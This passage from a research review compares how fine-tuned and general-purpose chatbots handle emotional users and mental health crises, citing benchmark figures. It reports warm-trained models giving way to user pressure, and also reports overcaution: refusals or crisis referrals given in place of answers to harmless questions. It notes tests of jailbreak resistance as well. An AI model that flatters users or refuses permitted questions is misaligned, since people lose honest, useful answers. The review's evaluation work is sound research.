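Their other results suggest that tone does matter. They trained a third version of each model on replies whose tone varied by subject, such as warm for emotional support and direct for mathematics. They also repeated the comparison with 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the test tasks, which caused much less damage overall. On a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true, the uniformly warm model scored 0.03 to 0.29 below the model with varied tone in all six comparisons. The varied data included firm replies to users seeking agreement, so the advantage may come from practice in disagreeing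 as much as from less warmth.

A decisive experiment would train small and large models on original, warm and cold versions of the same replies, then test them with sad users who hold wrong beliefs. Neither team did all of this, and neither used counsellors' sessions. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, add that the mix of conversational patterns in empathetic training data affects how well a model keeps to its limits.

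Emotional messages can also make a model too cautious. When Shi and colleagues added phrases expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.29, and it sometimes offered crisis resources instead of answering. After warm training on the examples chosen to resemble the tests, its accuracy fell only from 0.53 to 0.49. Fine-tuning can reduce one kind of inappropriate response while increasing another.

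### Purpose-built chatbots in a crisis

Tests of how chatbots handle crises give opposite results for specialised models, depending on which ones the researchers chose. *TrustMH-Bench* compared six models specialised for mental health with six general-purpose ones. Specialised models such as SoulChat2 and Simpsybot were consistently worse than general-purpose models, including the small GPT-4o-mini, at identifying a crisis, judging its severity and deciding when to escalate. GPT-4o-mini was best at naming the type of crisis, and GPT-5.1 was best at judging suicide risk and escalating. SoulChat2 and Simpsybot also refused only about 70 per cent of requests designed to get round their safety training.

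The specialised models tended to underestimate how serious a risk was, possibly because they were trained on counselling conversations, most of which aren't emergencies. But *TrustMH-Bench* didn't test the same models before fine-tuning, and size clearly matters, since the larger of two versions of Meditron did far better than the smaller. General-purpose models had serious faults too. GPT-4o-mini rejected only 36 per cent of users' statements about harmful or irresponsible actions, practically the same as Simpsybot's 35 per cent.

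Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, found a large advantage for Ash, a commercial chatbot built for mental health. They put published test questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to Ash and six general-purpose models. Overall, 6.2 per cent of Ash's replies were potentially harmful, compared with 18 to 52 per cent for the others. These are the results for five of the seven:

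| Subject | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.4% | 12% | 29% | 8.2% | 12.5% |
| Eating disorders | 8.4% | 18% | 54% | 40.1% | 35.1% |
| Substance use | 9.9% | 31% | 45% | 19.8% | 4.1% |

All seven scored close to 100 per cent on two other published tests, which used plainly dangerous requests and attempts to trick the model over several turns.

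Ash was also cautious with harmless questions. Clinicians had rated some of the 30 questions related to suicide as very low risk. Ash answered these directly only 5 per cent of the time, while the three GPT-5 models always did. A worried parent or a student looking for facts might find Ash unhelpful. A chatbot can more easily achieve a low rate of harmful replies if it avoids answering.

Four of the six authors work for Ash's developer, Slingshot AI. The team tested the general-purpose models without a therapeutic prompt or the safeguards of a finished product, and acknowledges that well-configured versions might do better. The comparison also can't separate the effect of Ash's training from the effects of its other design choices.

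The same paper includes rare evidence from real use. In a sample of 20,000 conversations with Ash, clinicians confirmed 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that its separate safety classifier had missed. The chatbot itself had given crisis resources in 77 of them. Reviewers also read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six that involved such a risk. Ash had given resources in all six. That is encouraging, but with so few cases, the true share in which it gives resources could be as low as 54 per cent. No general-purpose chatbot went through the same audit.

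The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), which covers 11 studies, also favours chatbots designed by clinicians and concludes that careful clinical design matters more than the underlying technology. General-purpose chatbots had trouble with questions of intermediate risk, and in one of the studies 48 per cent of commercial mental health apps never directed a suicidal user to emergency services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, describes both specialised chatbots and general-purpose models as inconsistent on suicide-related prompts.

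*CRADLE Bench* (2025) is a cleaner test of fine-tuning because it compares fine-tuned models with their originals. It trained three open models to label crises in text. The share of cases labelled exactly right rose by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points, for instance from 72.8 to 77.8 per cent for Llama 3.3. Training models to recognise danger can evidently improve recognition, though modestly. The models only classified text, so the result doesn't show whether they would respond well to the person who wrote it.

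### Recognising danger and acting on it

Leading general-purpose models now do very well on some clinician-designed tests. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) ran 33 models in 125 configurations through 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. Most of the conversations involved one or more of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and the danger could emerge gradually. GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, at about 99 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest on handling risk, at 96.

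Almost every configuration scored close to the maximum for supportive conversation and clinical judgement. Scores for exploring risk were much lower, averaging 79.9 and ranging from 22.1 to 93.1. Exploring risk requires asking about it, for example whether a suicidal client has a plan or whether a violent partner is at home. A model can sound caring without asking such questions. Therapeutic instructions mainly helped the weaker models, so the best ones may already have learned most of what such instructions can add.

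GPT-4o played the clients and scored the conversations, agreeing with clinicians' consensus on 94 per cent of items. Vowels and colleagues checked that the simulated clients resembled real people, but the real conversations they used came from a service that excluded anyone at risk, so the check doesn't show that the suicidal clients were realistic.

*DistressBench* (2026) tests more strictly what a model does after it recognises a crisis. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote its 718 conversations and specified what a good reply to each should contain. Across 25 leading models, the most common failure was incomplete action. In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one required step, such as naming the right crisis service. A single omission counts, so many of these replies may have been mostly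 good. But a caller to a crisis line may need exactly the missing step, and an ordinary safety test would not catch the omission in a sympathetic reply, because the reply contains nothing harmful.
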